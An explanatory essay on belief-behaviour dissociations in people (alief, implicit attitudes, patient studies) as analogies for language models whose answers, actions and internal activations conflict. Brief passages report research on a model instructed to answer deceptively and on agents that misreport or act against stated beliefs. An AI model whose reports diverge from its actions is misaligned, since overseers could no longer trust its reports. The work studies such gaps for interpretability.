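# Human belief-behaviour dissociations as analogies for conflicting signals in language models

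## Three kinds of evidence about what a person or a model believes

Psychologists call it a dissociation when two measures that they expect to agree do not. For example, someone may sincerely say one thing and do another, or confidently give a reason for a choice that the reason did not influence. Researchers have found conflicts that look similar in language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can ask a model a question, watch what it does, and measure the numbers inside it while it works, and the results do not always match. Researchers have tested and debated the human cases for much longer, so it is natural to ask whether those cases help in deciding what a model believes, if it believes anything.

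Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the first, Anna has moved her kitchen bin from under the sink to a spot beside the door. When a friend asks where it is, she answers "by the door". Ten minutes later, she goes to throw away a teabag and opens the cupboard under the sink. Suppose a researcher could record her brain activity at that moment and use a classifier, trained on earlier recordings of her, to predict which of the two places she was thinking of. The classifier's output is "by the door".

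The second case is a language model that handles orders for a stationery shop. The owner asks about printer paper, and the model answers that the shop has run out. In its next step, it issues an order to ship twenty boxes. A researcher applies a classifier that distinguishes "in stock" from "sold out" to the model's internal numbers and gets "in stock".

Anna's speech and brain recording match each other but conflict with what her hand does, and hardly anyone would doubt that she believes the bin is by the door. It is less clear what the model believes when its action and internal reading match each other but conflict with its answer.

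### Asking and watching

Verbal reports are the easiest evidence to collect and the most detailed, since people can be asked about nearly anything. But people can also lie, misremember, or not know why they acted as they did. For models, there is a further complication. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that after a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it again on people's ratings of its responses, which makes it better at telling users what they want to hear. A model's answer may therefore reflect what is true, what will please the user, or both.

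People's actions can be used to check what they say. Economists often pay people for forecasts using rules that reward honest forecasts the most. One rule pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it does not, where x is the announced probability. A person who thinks rain is 70% likely expects to earn 79 cents by announcing 0.7 and 75 cents by announcing 0.9. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that such payments would work on a model, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it.

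Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments) and made 16 different requests about each case. Some requests asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, sometimes with stated costs or betting odds. Without using payments, they inferred a single degree of belief for each case from one group of responses and used it to predict the other group. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

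So a clash between what a model states and what it decides may be partly a weakness of less capable systems. I would not go further than that on this evidence, because

 every decision here was still an answer to a prompt, and Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from outputs alone, without looking inside the models.

### Looking inside

Brain scans and electrodes give an imprecise and partial picture of what happens in a person's brain. Researchers who have a copy of a model can see every number in its computation and change any of them.

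A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "New Orleans is in", it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a sentence, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It produces actions the same way, so the order for twenty boxes is a string of tokens that the shop's software carries out.

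A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers, partly using information from earlier tokens. The list after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. The model turns the activation from the last layer into a score for each candidate token, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total to get the output probabilities.

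The usual instrument for reading activations is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true. It computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), and b is a constant that shifts the cut-off. Researchers find w and b by fitting them to examples with known labels. Probes have rivals, among them a method that picks out the J-space, the internal directions that dispose a model to say particular words.

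In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, "Paris is in France" produces h = (3, 1) and "Paris is in Peru" produces h = (−1, 3). After training on many such sentences, the probe has weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −1. Its score for the true sentence is 2·3 − 1·1 − 1 = 4, and its score for the false one is 2·(−1) − 1·3 − 1 = −6. A score above zero counts as "true", so the probe classifies both correctly.

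Suppose this model's owner asks it whether each sentence is true, and the later layers compute the score for "Yes" as the first number plus twice the second, while "No" always scores 3. The true sentence gives 3 + 2 = 5 and the false one gives −1 + 6 = 5, so the model answers "Yes" to both with a probability of 88%. An observer can decode truth from the activation, but the model does not use it to answer.

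An intervention confirms this. The researcher deletes the probe's direction from the activation by subtracting (h·w / w·w) times w, which turns both activations into (1, 2). The probe now gives both sentences the same score, −1, but the score for "Yes" is still 5. If she instead subtracts (1, 2) from the true sentence's original activation, she gets (2, −1). The probe's score stays at 4, but the probability of "Yes" falls to about 5%.

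If deleting a piece of information leaves the answer unchanged, that proves less in a real model than in the toy model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the model may still use the information, because a second copy may be stored elsewhere. They also note that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe's accuracy can be misleading too, because a flexible enough probe can fit random labels. Careful researchers therefore also train a probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy.

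Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran an experiment similar to the toy one on Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized Google model, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke its activations into a dictionary of 16,384 directions and ranked them by how closely they line up with a truth probe, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to them. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 directions. Deleting shared directions flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting directions that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The gap shrank to 12% against 8.5% when they computed the rankings on one half of the data and tested on the other, so the finding about which deletions had more effect seems more reliable than the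 sizes of the effects.

Activations can also affect a model's output even when probes read them poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Activations in the middle layers affected the count, although probes read the count from them poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count easily, but changing the activations had no effect on it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, collected all three kinds of evidence on one system. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small maze drawn in text, with a key and a locked door. In three cases given as illustrations, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. Three cases cannot show how common this is, and the reports came from separate runs of the model, so the answer and the move did not come from the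 same computation. The interventions provide stronger evidence. Transplanting reasoning text from another decision into the model's reasoning changed its move to match, while editing internal states gave only limited control, even though probes could read those states very well.

### What a dissociation licenses

Neuropsychologists, who study people with brain injuries, have argued for decades about what to infer when an injury impairs one ability more than another. In a single dissociation, a patient does badly on one task and normally on another. This doesn't prove that separate systems handle the two tasks, because one task may just be harder. For example, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones probably has one damaged reading system that fails first on the harder words.

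A double dissociation adds a second patient with the reverse pattern. Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes a famous pair of patients, HM and KF. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the theory of the day, in which information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. KF, after a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. If long-term storage depended on the short-term store that KF had lost, he should have failed at both. Task difficulty cannot explain both cases in any simple way, because HM did better on the short-term task and KF did better on the long-term one.

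Davies insists that this is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, show how it can go wrong. Two tasks may depend on the same mental resource in different ways. Performance on task A might fall steadily as the resource is lost, while performance on task C holds up through moderate losses and then collapses. A patient who has lost 25% of the resource would then do better on C than on A, and one who has lost 70% would do better on A than on C. This looks like a double dissociation, even though the patients differ only in how much they have lost. Comparing the patients with each other on each task avoids the mistake. Here the mildly injured patient does better on both tasks, whereas in a true crossover each patient would do better on one.

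The other problem is noise. If a test gives the same person different scores on different days, some people will show a gap between two tests by chance. Bates and colleagues add that the usual correlation between the tests also matters, because a modest gap between two scores that nearly always move together is more unusual than a large gap between two that don't.

A measure that shows no change can also mislead. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, compare measures of awareness to a barometer whose needle sometimes sticks, so the pressure can change while the needle stays still. They prefer experiments in which one change pushes two measures in opposite directions, because a sticky needle may fail to move but should not systematically move the wrong way.

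All of these cautions also apply to models. A probe that gets 90% of questions right where the model's answers get 70% is a single dissociation, and the probe may have had an easier task because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples. However, researchers can run the same model again from the same starting state, with and without a particular edit. This is a large advantage over studying patients such as HM, whose temporal lobe surgery could not be reversed.

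### What an analogy has to supply

Anna and the stationery model resemble each other, but that alone doesn't make the comparison useful. A useful comparison matches specific parts of the model to specific parts of the person and suggests a test that nobody would otherwise have thought to run.

Someone might propose that the model ships the paper out of habit, as Anna goes to the old cupboard. (Philosophers use the word "alief" for one kind of automatic state that conflicts with belief.) This proposal needs a counterpart for habit, and patterns that were frequent in the model's training text would be a reasonable candidate. If the proposal is right, the model should place the mistaken order often when the request has a familiar wording and less often when the wording is odd. If the wording makes no difference, this version of the analogy fails.

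In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), researchers disabled different components of language models and scored the resulting text with a test adapted from the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. Without claiming that the models have aphasia, they asked, as clinicians do, which kind of damage leads to which kind of breakdown. Disabling the components that move information between tokens produced different patterns of breakdown from disabling those that process each token separately. Differences between models and people can also be useful. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) recommends starting from something a model is known to lack and predicting which human errors it should therefore never make.

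The same demand applies to blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond correctly to things they deny seeing. The unseen information guides their responses, so a fact that a probe recovers from a model but that is missing from its answer is comparable only if it also guides some response. Researchers can test this by intervening on the model's representation of the fact.

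## Alief: automatic responses that contradict sincere belief

Anna knew where her bin was but still opened the cupboard where it used to be. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) collected cases like hers and argued that philosophers need a new kind of mental state to describe them. She starts with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. A reporter watched one visitor clutch the glass wall with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, too frightened to move towards the transparent middle. Other visitors managed to stride to the centre.

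Gendler argues that the people who walk to the centre of the glass walkway must believe it will hold, because nobody with any doubt about that would step onto it. But many of them also feel that they are about to fall and should get off. She calls this second state an alief. A person can believe that the walkway is safe and, as she loosely puts it, "alieve" that it is dangerous.

### Fudge, bedpans and bottles of sugar

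Much of Gendler's evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin, who spent decades showing that educated Western adults often act as if they believed in magic. In one study, he and his colleagues gave people a square of good chocolate fudge to eat, then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a muffin or disc and the other like realistic dog faeces. People knew that the ingredients were identical but were still very reluctant to eat the piece shaped like faeces. Rozin also found that people didn't want to eat soup from a brand-new bedpan or wear a laundered shirt once worn by someone they disliked. People also threw darts less accurately at photographs of people they liked than at photographs of neutral faces.

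In another experiment, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles. They then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". Afterwards they were reluctant to consume sugar from the "cyanide" bottle, although they knew this was foolish.

Four years later, Rozin's team ran a variation in which one bottle of sugar had the label "sucrose, table sugar" and the other had "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a skull and crossbones also preceded by "not". The experimenter sweetened one cup of fruit drink from each bottle. People were still reluctant to drink from the cup with the "not poison" sugar, though somewhat less so than in the original study.

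Gendler does not report how many people hesitated or how many eventually drank. Her argument depends only on the reluctance being real and common, but figures would help show how strongly aliefs compete with beliefs.

### What an alief is

Gendler defines a typical alief as a mental state whose representational, affective and behavioural contents are linked by association. On the Skywalk, these are the look of a cliff edge, fear, and a readiness to step back. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts triggers all three together, whether or not she is aware of it. The alief makes a visitor ready to step back but doesn't make her do it, so she can keep walking even when frightened.

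An alief can be occurrent or dispositional. It is occurrent when the look of the drop is making someone tense up. Someone who has never been near a canyon, but who would tense up there, has the same alief as a disposition. Gendler thinks that these dispositions come from past experience or evolution, and that humans share this kind of state with other animals. She chose the name partly because aliefs are associative, automatic and arational (neither rational nor irrational).

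Stepping onto a wooden porch also triggers an alief, but people don't notice it because the porch looks as solid as they believe it is. Aliefs become noticeable when they conflict with beliefs. Gendler's examples of such conflicts include some automatic racial reactions in people who sincerely reject racism.

She rejects several more familiar explanations. The Skywalk visitors are not trying to fool anyone. They are not deceiving themselves, since a self-deceived person resists admitting the truth and these visitors readily say that the glass is safe. People in these cases are not gambling either, because someone who throws a dart at a friend's photograph doesn't sigh with relief afterwards that the friend is unharmed.

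Forgetting is harder to rule out, and it would naturally explain what Anna did. Gendler answers with a story about a trip for which she had left her wallet at home and had to borrow cash from a friend when she arrived. While telling him she needed the money because she didn't have her wallet, she was rummaging in her bag for the wallet to put the money in. She had not forgotten that she didn't have it, because she was talking about it.

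The "not poison" label gives a reason to doubt that people on the Skywalk are afraid because they imagine that they are falling. Someone who believes or imagines something accepts it as true, either in reality or in the imagined scene. The person with the fruit drink believes that it contains no cyanide, and if the label makes her imagine anything, it should be the same thing. Gendler concludes that the word "poison" and the skull trigger the old associations despite the "not".

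She argues that if someone knows two phrases mean the same thing, imagining one is imagining the other, but the two phrases can still trigger different aliefs. For example, someone who fears the number 13 may react to "13" but not to "7 + 6".

People also have less control over aliefs than over imagination. They can imagine a dragon on request, but they cannot acquire a new alief just by deciding to. They can produce one indirectly, for example by setting a watch five minutes fast. The owner hurries after looking at the watch, even while remembering that it is fast. Tricking oneself into a false belief, by contrast, usually requires losing track of the trick.

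Gendler thought that aliefs guide much of everyday behaviour, not just these odd cases. As evidence, she relied on "priming" experiments, in which exposure to certain words is supposed to change what people do. In one, people who had rearranged sentences containing words about old age walked more slowly to the lift. She wrote that hundreds of studies had established the basic phenomenon. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce the slow-walking result, so her larger claim has weaker support than it seemed to have in 2008, though the Skywalk and fudge examples do not depend on it.

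### Does the hesitant walker believe that the glass is safe?

Suppose a visitor called Maria says sincerely that the Skywalk is safe, then shudders and grips the rail as she steps onto it. The operator offers her a bet that the glass will hold the next thousand visitors, then shows her a detailed engineering report, and finally has her cross fifty times.

Most of the philosophers in this debate could agree that, probably, Maria will bet on the glass, the report will leave her shudder mostly unchanged, and the fifty crossings will weaken it. They disagree about what this shows.

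Gendler holds the judgement view, on which people believe what they sincerely endorse, as long as the endorsement fits a general pattern of sensible reasoning. Maria's bet therefore shows what she believes. The report changes nothing because she was already certain, and practice changes her alief by building new associations. Gendler raises the stakes by imagining her own child in danger at the far end of a glass bridge. She thinks she would cross with her eyes open, as certain of the bridge as if the drop were five feet, but would still shudder.

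Albahari's *Alief or belief?* (2013) probably gives the best argument for this part of the judgement view. Fiona, who has a severe phobia of heights, and a calm visitor both say that the walkway is safe, would bet on it, and draw the same conclusions from it. The obvious explanation for the calm visitor's behaviour is that he believes the walkway is safe. It would be strange to reject that explanation for the same behaviour in Fiona just because she is also terrified.

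On the action view, to believe something is to be disposed to act and feel in ways that would make sense if it were true. By this definition, someone who wants to stay alive and edges along the rail doesn't fully believe that the floor is safe, whatever she says. The view has the advantage of covering creatures that cannot speak. Albahari describes a cat that paws at a can when its owner opens the fridge and gets frantic if he withholds the food. It is natural to say that the cat believes there is food.

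In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne defends the action view against opponents who say that beliefs are intelligent states and that only the states behind speech and conscious judgement are intelligent enough. He replies that human mental states in general meet such standards only imperfectly, so the states behind automatic behaviour are equally good candidates for belief.

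The bet is a problem for the action view because betting is also an action, and Maria may have bet a lot of money on the glass. A defender has to explain why a shudder should count against her belief more than a large stake counts for it. He could say that only high-stakes choices matter, but then Maria believes the glass is safe, just as she does on the judgement view. Gendler accepts that a philosopher could preserve the link between belief and behaviour in this way, but objects that the repaired theory would still misdescribe what makes people act.

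The action view is better at explaining the effect of practice. Maria might have been slightly unsure at first that the glass was safe, and become surer with each of her fifty safe crossings. To test this against Gendler's explanation, Maria could watch fifty other people cross, which would give her the same evidence about the glass without any bodily practice. If she shuddered just as much on her own next crossing, that would favour Gendler's explanation.

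An older proposal falls between these two views. The philosopher H. H. Price, whom Gendler discusses, described people who avoid walking under ladders but walk under them without a qualm when they are about to miss a train. He called their attitude a half-belief, which they drop when something important is at stake. Gendler thinks he may be right about ladders. But if the only way to the station were a glass bridge over a chasm, she doubts that the fear of missing a train would remove the fear of crossing the bridge.

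Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that the question of whether someone holds a belief sometimes has no yes-or-no answer. He treats belief as a cluster of dispositions to judge, feel and act in certain ways. Someone who has many of them but lacks many others is in an "in-between" state. Maria is disposed to say that the glass is safe and to bet on it, but not to walk across it calmly.

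In a later version of *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he describes Ben, who learns from an email that a bridge on his way to work is closed. The next day Ben drives towards the bridge, remembers, and smacks his forehead. He does the same the day after. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he asks his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route passes the shop.

Ben is a better case for this view than Maria. His old picture of the route affects his planning as well as his steering, so friends who assumed he believes the bridge is closed would make many wrong predictions. Maria's fear affects little besides how she feels and walks. The view also implies, oddly, that fifty crossings would bring her closer to full belief, even though she would have the same evidence as someone who watched from the rim and would say and bet the same as before. Schwitzgebel could accept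 this, since on his account walking calmly is part of having the belief.

Albahari thinks all of these philosophers go wrong by applying one treatment to every case. Her contextual view uses a three-step procedure. The first step is to describe the two conflicting tendencies. The second is to check which side the person sincerely endorses, including in how they bet and reason, and count that as a belief. The third is to ask how the person would act and feel, apart from their reflective behaviour, if they really believed the opposite.

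Maria only trembles on the walkway and carries on. If she believed that it was dangerous, she would be terrified and would scramble to get off, so her trembling is an alief. Fiona, by contrast, feels and behaves just as she would if her life were at risk, and Albahari concludes that she has two contradictory beliefs, that the walkway is safe and that it is unsafe.

This rests on a claim about what each state evolved to do. Beliefs track how things are, so that people and animals can act to get what they want. Aliefs speed up reactions by preparing the body for something that the belief system may then accept or reject. The bet and the report ought to leave Fiona as frightened as before. That is awkward for Albahari, because if Fiona's fear were a belief, a good engineering report should weaken it. Albahari could reply that the fear is a belief that works badly, just as a broken clock is still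 an instrument for telling the time.

Absent-mindedness raises a different difficulty. A man flips the switch for a bulb he knows has blown. For a moment he acts as he would if he thought the bulb worked, so the third step seems to imply that he has a contradictory belief. Albahari rejects this conclusion because he would stop as soon as he thought about it. She says he believes the bulb is broken and an in-between belief explains the slip, and she would treat someone who keeps going to the old place for the bin the same way. This seems right about Anna. But Albahari's account adds a requirement to the three steps, that a belief must last, and how long it must last is a matter of judgement.

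### Do we need a new mental state?

Some critics accept that people behave as Gendler describes but deny that explaining it requires anything new. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of her cases. Maria, for example, might believe the glass is safe but find the dizziness unpleasant and want it to stop. The report would then not stop her shudder because she never doubted the glass, and practice would help because she got used to the dizziness. This explanation is simple, and it suits the Skywalk, where what the eyes see conflicts with what the body feels. It is less clear what the equivalent explanation would be for the "not poison" label, which doesn't cause dizziness.

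In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum (2012) presents a dilemma. Either an alief can contain a complete thought, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", or it consists only of associated items, such as *cyanide*, *danger*, *avoid*. If it contains a complete thought, he sees no difference between it and a belief, since the belief that there is a tiger in my bed also comes with fear and a readiness to run. He suggests that even thoughts about penguins or coffee mugs may carry a slight feeling and prepare certain movements, but admits that the evidence for this is still thin.

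He argues that if the alief is only a string of associations, it cannot explain why people avoid the bottle with the cyanide label but not other things in the room, such as the window. A loose sequence of ideas about poison and danger might make someone nervous in general, but to connect the danger to that bottle, the person needs a thought about the bottle.

Gendler could answer that a frog arguably aims its tongue at a fly by sight, without any sentence-like thought about the fly, and that the sight of the label might likewise both set off the fear and direct it. Mandelbaum would ask how this works for an unlabelled cup of fruit drink containing sugar from the labelled bottle. The person has to keep track of where the sugar came from, which looks more like thinking than like a reflex.

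Mandelbaum's other argument concerns clothing that once belonged to a celebrity. Admirers will pay extra for it, but much less extra if someone has washed it. Few people would say that a film star leaves an essence in a sweater, yet admirers behave as if they had reasoned that the essence is in the fabric and that washing removes things from fabric. Mandelbaum argues that beliefs can combine in this way but associations can't. He suspects that unconscious beliefs are responsible, which would mean that people hold many contradictory beliefs.

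Rozin's participants hesitated to wear a disliked person's shirt even after it had been laundered, which makes it less convincing that they were reasoning unconsciously about what washing removes. If they were, their reluctance should have disappeared, unless they thought nastiness was harder to wash out than fame. Perhaps washing weakens both the aversion to a disliked person's clothes and the appeal of a famous person's without eliminating either. But a mere association could weaken in the same way, because a freshly laundered sweater brings its former owner less vividly to mind. An experimenter could test whether association explains the effect by making a sweater look and smell new without cleaning it.

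Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, is more sympathetic but asks what is gained by bundling three things together. The sight of the drop causes the anxiety, which causes the hesitation, so an explanation seems to need only the separate parts. Mandelbaum similarly objects that the fear explains why the visitor feels afraid and the motor response explains why she backs away, which leaves nothing for the alief as a whole to explain. Gendler had anticipated this worry, replying that the bundle might come first, in infants and animals, and that separate beliefs and desires might develop out of it.

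Nagel also points out that if belief requires a grasp of the difference between appearance and reality, animals probably have only aliefs. But a hungry animal and a full one will treat the same hidden food differently. Either hunger gives the animal a different alief, in which case the theory needs a great many aliefs, or the alief works together with a desire for food, although aliefs were supposed to be special partly because they could produce action without desire.

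### Three tests

Participants in this debate repeatedly use three tests for whether a state is a belief: whether it responds to evidence, whether it combines with other beliefs in inference, and whether instruction can override it.

Gendler requires belief to change as soon as a person's total evidence changes, while aliefs respond to how things look. Maria's belief that the glass is safe easily meets this requirement. If an inspector announced that the glass had cracked, she would stop calling it safe and refuse the bet. The engineering report, however, had no effect on her shudder.

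This test could mean that beliefs do respond to evidence or that they ought to, a distinction Helton draws in *The Revisability View of Belief*. The first reading seems to exclude some ordinary beliefs. Albahari mentions people who think they drive better than the evidence suggests, and nobody wants to deny that they believe it. The second reading excludes very little until someone explains why failing to respond to evidence is a fault in the driver's belief but not in the shudder.

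Nagel objects that automatic responses can follow the evidence better than considered judgement does. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks. Two pay well at first but lose money overall, and the other two pay less but make money overall. Before players in the original experiment could report any difference between the decks, they began to favour the good ones and to sweat slightly when about to draw from the bad ones. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card, and most could explain their preference by the 80th. Critics replied that the questions were too crude to detect what players already knew, but agreed that players could choose well without first making a conscious judgement.

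Sincere opinions can also change without good evidence, even when automatic attitudes do not. In a 1959 experiment, people spent an hour on tedious tasks with spools and pegs, and the researchers then paid them to tell the next person that it had been fun. Those who received $1 later described the tasks more favourably than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, while people paid $1 had to make sense of what they had said by deciding that they had rather enjoyed the tasks. When later researchers used a similar method and also measured automatic attitudes, low pay changed the opinions people reported but not their automatic attitudes.

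Maria can infer from "the glass is safe" that her son can cross too and that the ambulance at the gate isn't for them. Her fear doesn't lead her to warn the people behind her. Glüer and Wikforss argue that an account of belief should include its role in reasoning as well as in producing action. Gendler's point about 13 and "7 + 6" also concerns inference, because a state that could take part in arithmetic would treat them alike.

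Mandelbaum's example of the washed sweater is meant to show that supposed aliefs pass this test. If he is right, either they are beliefs or the test doesn't separate aliefs from beliefs. Beliefs can also fail the test. Ben knows that the bridge is closed but doesn't conclude that he will pass the dry cleaner's. If missing an obvious consequence disqualified a state from being a belief, people would have very few beliefs. A more workable test is how widely a state combines with others, though nobody in this debate offers a way to measure how much combining is enough for a belief. Maria's confidence in the glass combines with almost anything she thinks about, while her fear seems to combine with very little.

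When Maria is told to ignore the drop and walk normally, she can make her legs move but cannot stop shuddering. Practice does stop the shudder, and Gendler takes this difference as a sign that association is involved.

Nobody can change a belief on instruction either. If the operator told Maria to believe that the walkway was made of cheese, she couldn't. Gendler says that believing at will is close to conceptually impossible, and that alieving at will is impossible in practice. So the test has to be whether Maria's response changes when someone gives her information or asks her to attend to it. This version of the test separates cases that Gendler groups together. A reminder is enough to stop the man at the light switch, and presumably to stop Gendler rummaging in her bag, but Maria can tell herself throughout the crossing that the glass is safe and still shudder all the way. Fiona's fear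 also survives every reminder, and Albahari counts it as a belief.

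## Implicit and explicit attitudes in people and in language models

Maria's shudder on the Skywalk is easy to see, but automatic reactions to people of another race are usually too slight to notice, and the people who have them may not want to admit it. Gendler also counted these reactions as aliefs when they conflict with sincere belief. In 1998 the psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published the Implicit Association Test, a computer task for measuring such reactions. Researchers have since adapted it for language models. Many models that reject a stereotype when asked about it directly still reproduce it in the adapted test, which looks a lot like the human case.

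Psychologists call a measure explicit if people report their own attitude, and implicit if researchers infer the attitude from how people perform on some other task. These labels describe the methods, and psychologists still disagree about whether the two methods measure different attitudes in the same person.

### Sorting words against the clock

The test measures how quickly people sort words when two unrelated categories share a key. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, used it to find out how strongly Dutch people link Straattaal, a street variety of Dutch with many borrowed words, to migrants. Participants sorted six Straattaal words, such as *doekoe* (money), their Standard Dutch equivalents, and first names such as Samira and Thomas. One version of the test ran like this:

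| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straattaal words | Standard Dutch words | 48 |
| 2 | Names without a migration background | Names with a migration background | 48 |
| 3 and 4 | Straattaal words, names without a migration background | Standard Dutch words, names with a migration background | 96 |
| 5 | Names with a migration background | Names without a migration background | 48 |
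| 6 and 7 | Straattaal words, names with a migration background | Standard Dutch words, names without a migration background | 96 |

Suppose a participant, Sanne, strongly links Straattaal with migrants. In blocks 3 and 4 she must press the same key for the Straattaal word *doekoe* and the name Thomas, which feels awkward and slows her down. In blocks 6 and 7 *doekoe* shares a key with the name Samira, and she responds faster. The other blocks only teach her where the keys are. If she presses the wrong key, a red cross appears and she has to correct herself before going on. Some participants met the two pairings in the opposite order, so that practice would not favour either pairing.

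The researchers discarded responses quicker than 400 milliseconds or slower than ten seconds and added 600 milliseconds to the time of every error. They then used a formula that Greenwald, Brian Nosek and Mahzarin Banaji introduced in 2003:

score = (mean time with the awkward pairing − mean time with the easy pairing) / standard deviation of all those times

The standard deviation measures how widely Sanne's times vary. If she averages 900 milliseconds in block 3 and 750 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 300 across both, her score for that pair is 150 / 300 = 0.5. If she averages 800 milliseconds in block 4 and 700 in block 7, with a standard deviation of 250, her score for that pair is 0.4. Her final result is the average of the two scores, 0.45.

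Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people who respond slowly and erratically from getting high scores just because all their times are long. It also limits the score to 2. If every response took exactly 900 milliseconds with one pairing and 700 with the other, the standard deviation would be 100 and the score 200 / 100 = 2.

The 83 people in the Dutch study had a high average score of 0.99. But Straattaal developed among migrants from Turkey, Morocco, Suriname and the Dutch Antilles, and among the migrants' neighbours, so a linguist who knows this history and loves the dialect could score as high as someone who despises it. The same doubt applies to tests about race and crime. Someone may have seen the two linked in hundreds of news reports without thinking the reports were fair, and response times do not distinguish knowing a stereotype from agreeing with it.

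### What the scores predict

A useful measure should give roughly the same result when repeated. Psychologists express this consistency as a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues reported in 2017 that implicit measures taken one to two months apart correlated at about 0.54, compared with about 0.75 for direct questions about the same topics. Sanne's score of 0.45 could easily be 0.2 or 0.7 next month. Averages over large groups are much steadier, so the test is better suited to comparing groups than to diagnosing individuals.

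Scores also agree only weakly with what people report about themselves. In 2005 Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues pooled 126 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24. Measurement noise explains only part of this weakness. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.54 and 0.75 could correlate at no more than √(0.54 × 0.75) ≈ 0.64 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Correcting for this limit raises the correlation from 0.24 to about 0.38.

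Hofmann's team also found that the correlation was higher when people answered the direct questions more spontaneously and when the two measures covered more similar subjects. If people take a reaction-time test on pictures of Black and White faces and then fill in a questionnaire about affirmative action, a low correlation shows little about hidden attitudes, because the two measures have different subjects.

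Researchers have argued more heatedly about whether the Implicit Association Test predicts behaviour. Greenwald and colleagues pooled 122 reports in 2009 and found that scores on the test correlated with behaviour and judgements at about 0.27. Explicit measures predicted better overall, at about 0.36, but worse in studies of how White and Black people treat each other. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues looked only at racial and ethnic discrimination. They found correlations of about 0.15, which means the scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour, and concluded that the test predicted no better than simple explicit measures. Greenwald and two co-authors replied that small effects can add up when they affect many people, or the same people many times. Oswald's group answered that nobody had shown that the effects measured by the test add up in this way.

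A larger analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues in 2019, covering 217 reports and about 36,000 people, helps explain why the two sides kept getting different answers. The average correlation was 0.37 in 13 studies with closely matched measures and other careful design choices, and 0.02 in six studies without these features. One of those design choices was to have people choose between members of two groups instead of judging one person alone.

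None of this shows that the associations cause the behaviour, which would take an intervention, as it would with a language model. Patrick Forscher and colleagues collected 492 studies that tried to change implicit measures. Many succeeded, usually by a small amount, but the changes in scores did not explain any change in behaviour. Most of these studies used a single short session, and a few minutes of training may change how people do the test without changing the associations themselves. Still, if the associations drove discrimination, nearly 500 attempts to shift them should have produced some related change in behaviour.

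Many psychologists used to describe implicit attitudes as unconscious. Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this in 2014 by asking people to predict their results on five upcoming tests of their implicit attitudes toward different social groups. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, and more accurate than guesses based on how others would respond. Yet people's ordinary reports of their attitudes still matched their scores poorly.

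So people seem to notice the reaction but leave it out when asked what they think. Maria could do the same. If the operator asked her whether the glass was safe, she would say yes. She would also say yes if he asked whether she was going to shudder.

### Associations or stored claims

In the associative account that Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen set out in 2006, seeing a member of a group automatically activates whatever the person links with that group. The person may then judge whether the activated thought is true, and gives that judgement when asked directly. Repeatedly pairing a group with a quality should therefore change scores on implicit tests, while arguments should mostly change what people report.

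Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Banaji taught people that one of two invented tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites, was savage and the other peaceful, then told them that the descriptions had been swapped. People reversed their stated preferences, but their implicit scores hardly changed.

Defenders of the propositional account think that implicit scores reflect stored claims, such as "Niffites are violent", that people quickly retrieve. They can appeal to the same experiments, in which asking people to suppose that one tribe was good and the other bad produced as strong an implicit preference as long training did. Mandelbaum, who argued that aliefs are unconscious beliefs, takes a similar view of implicit attitudes.

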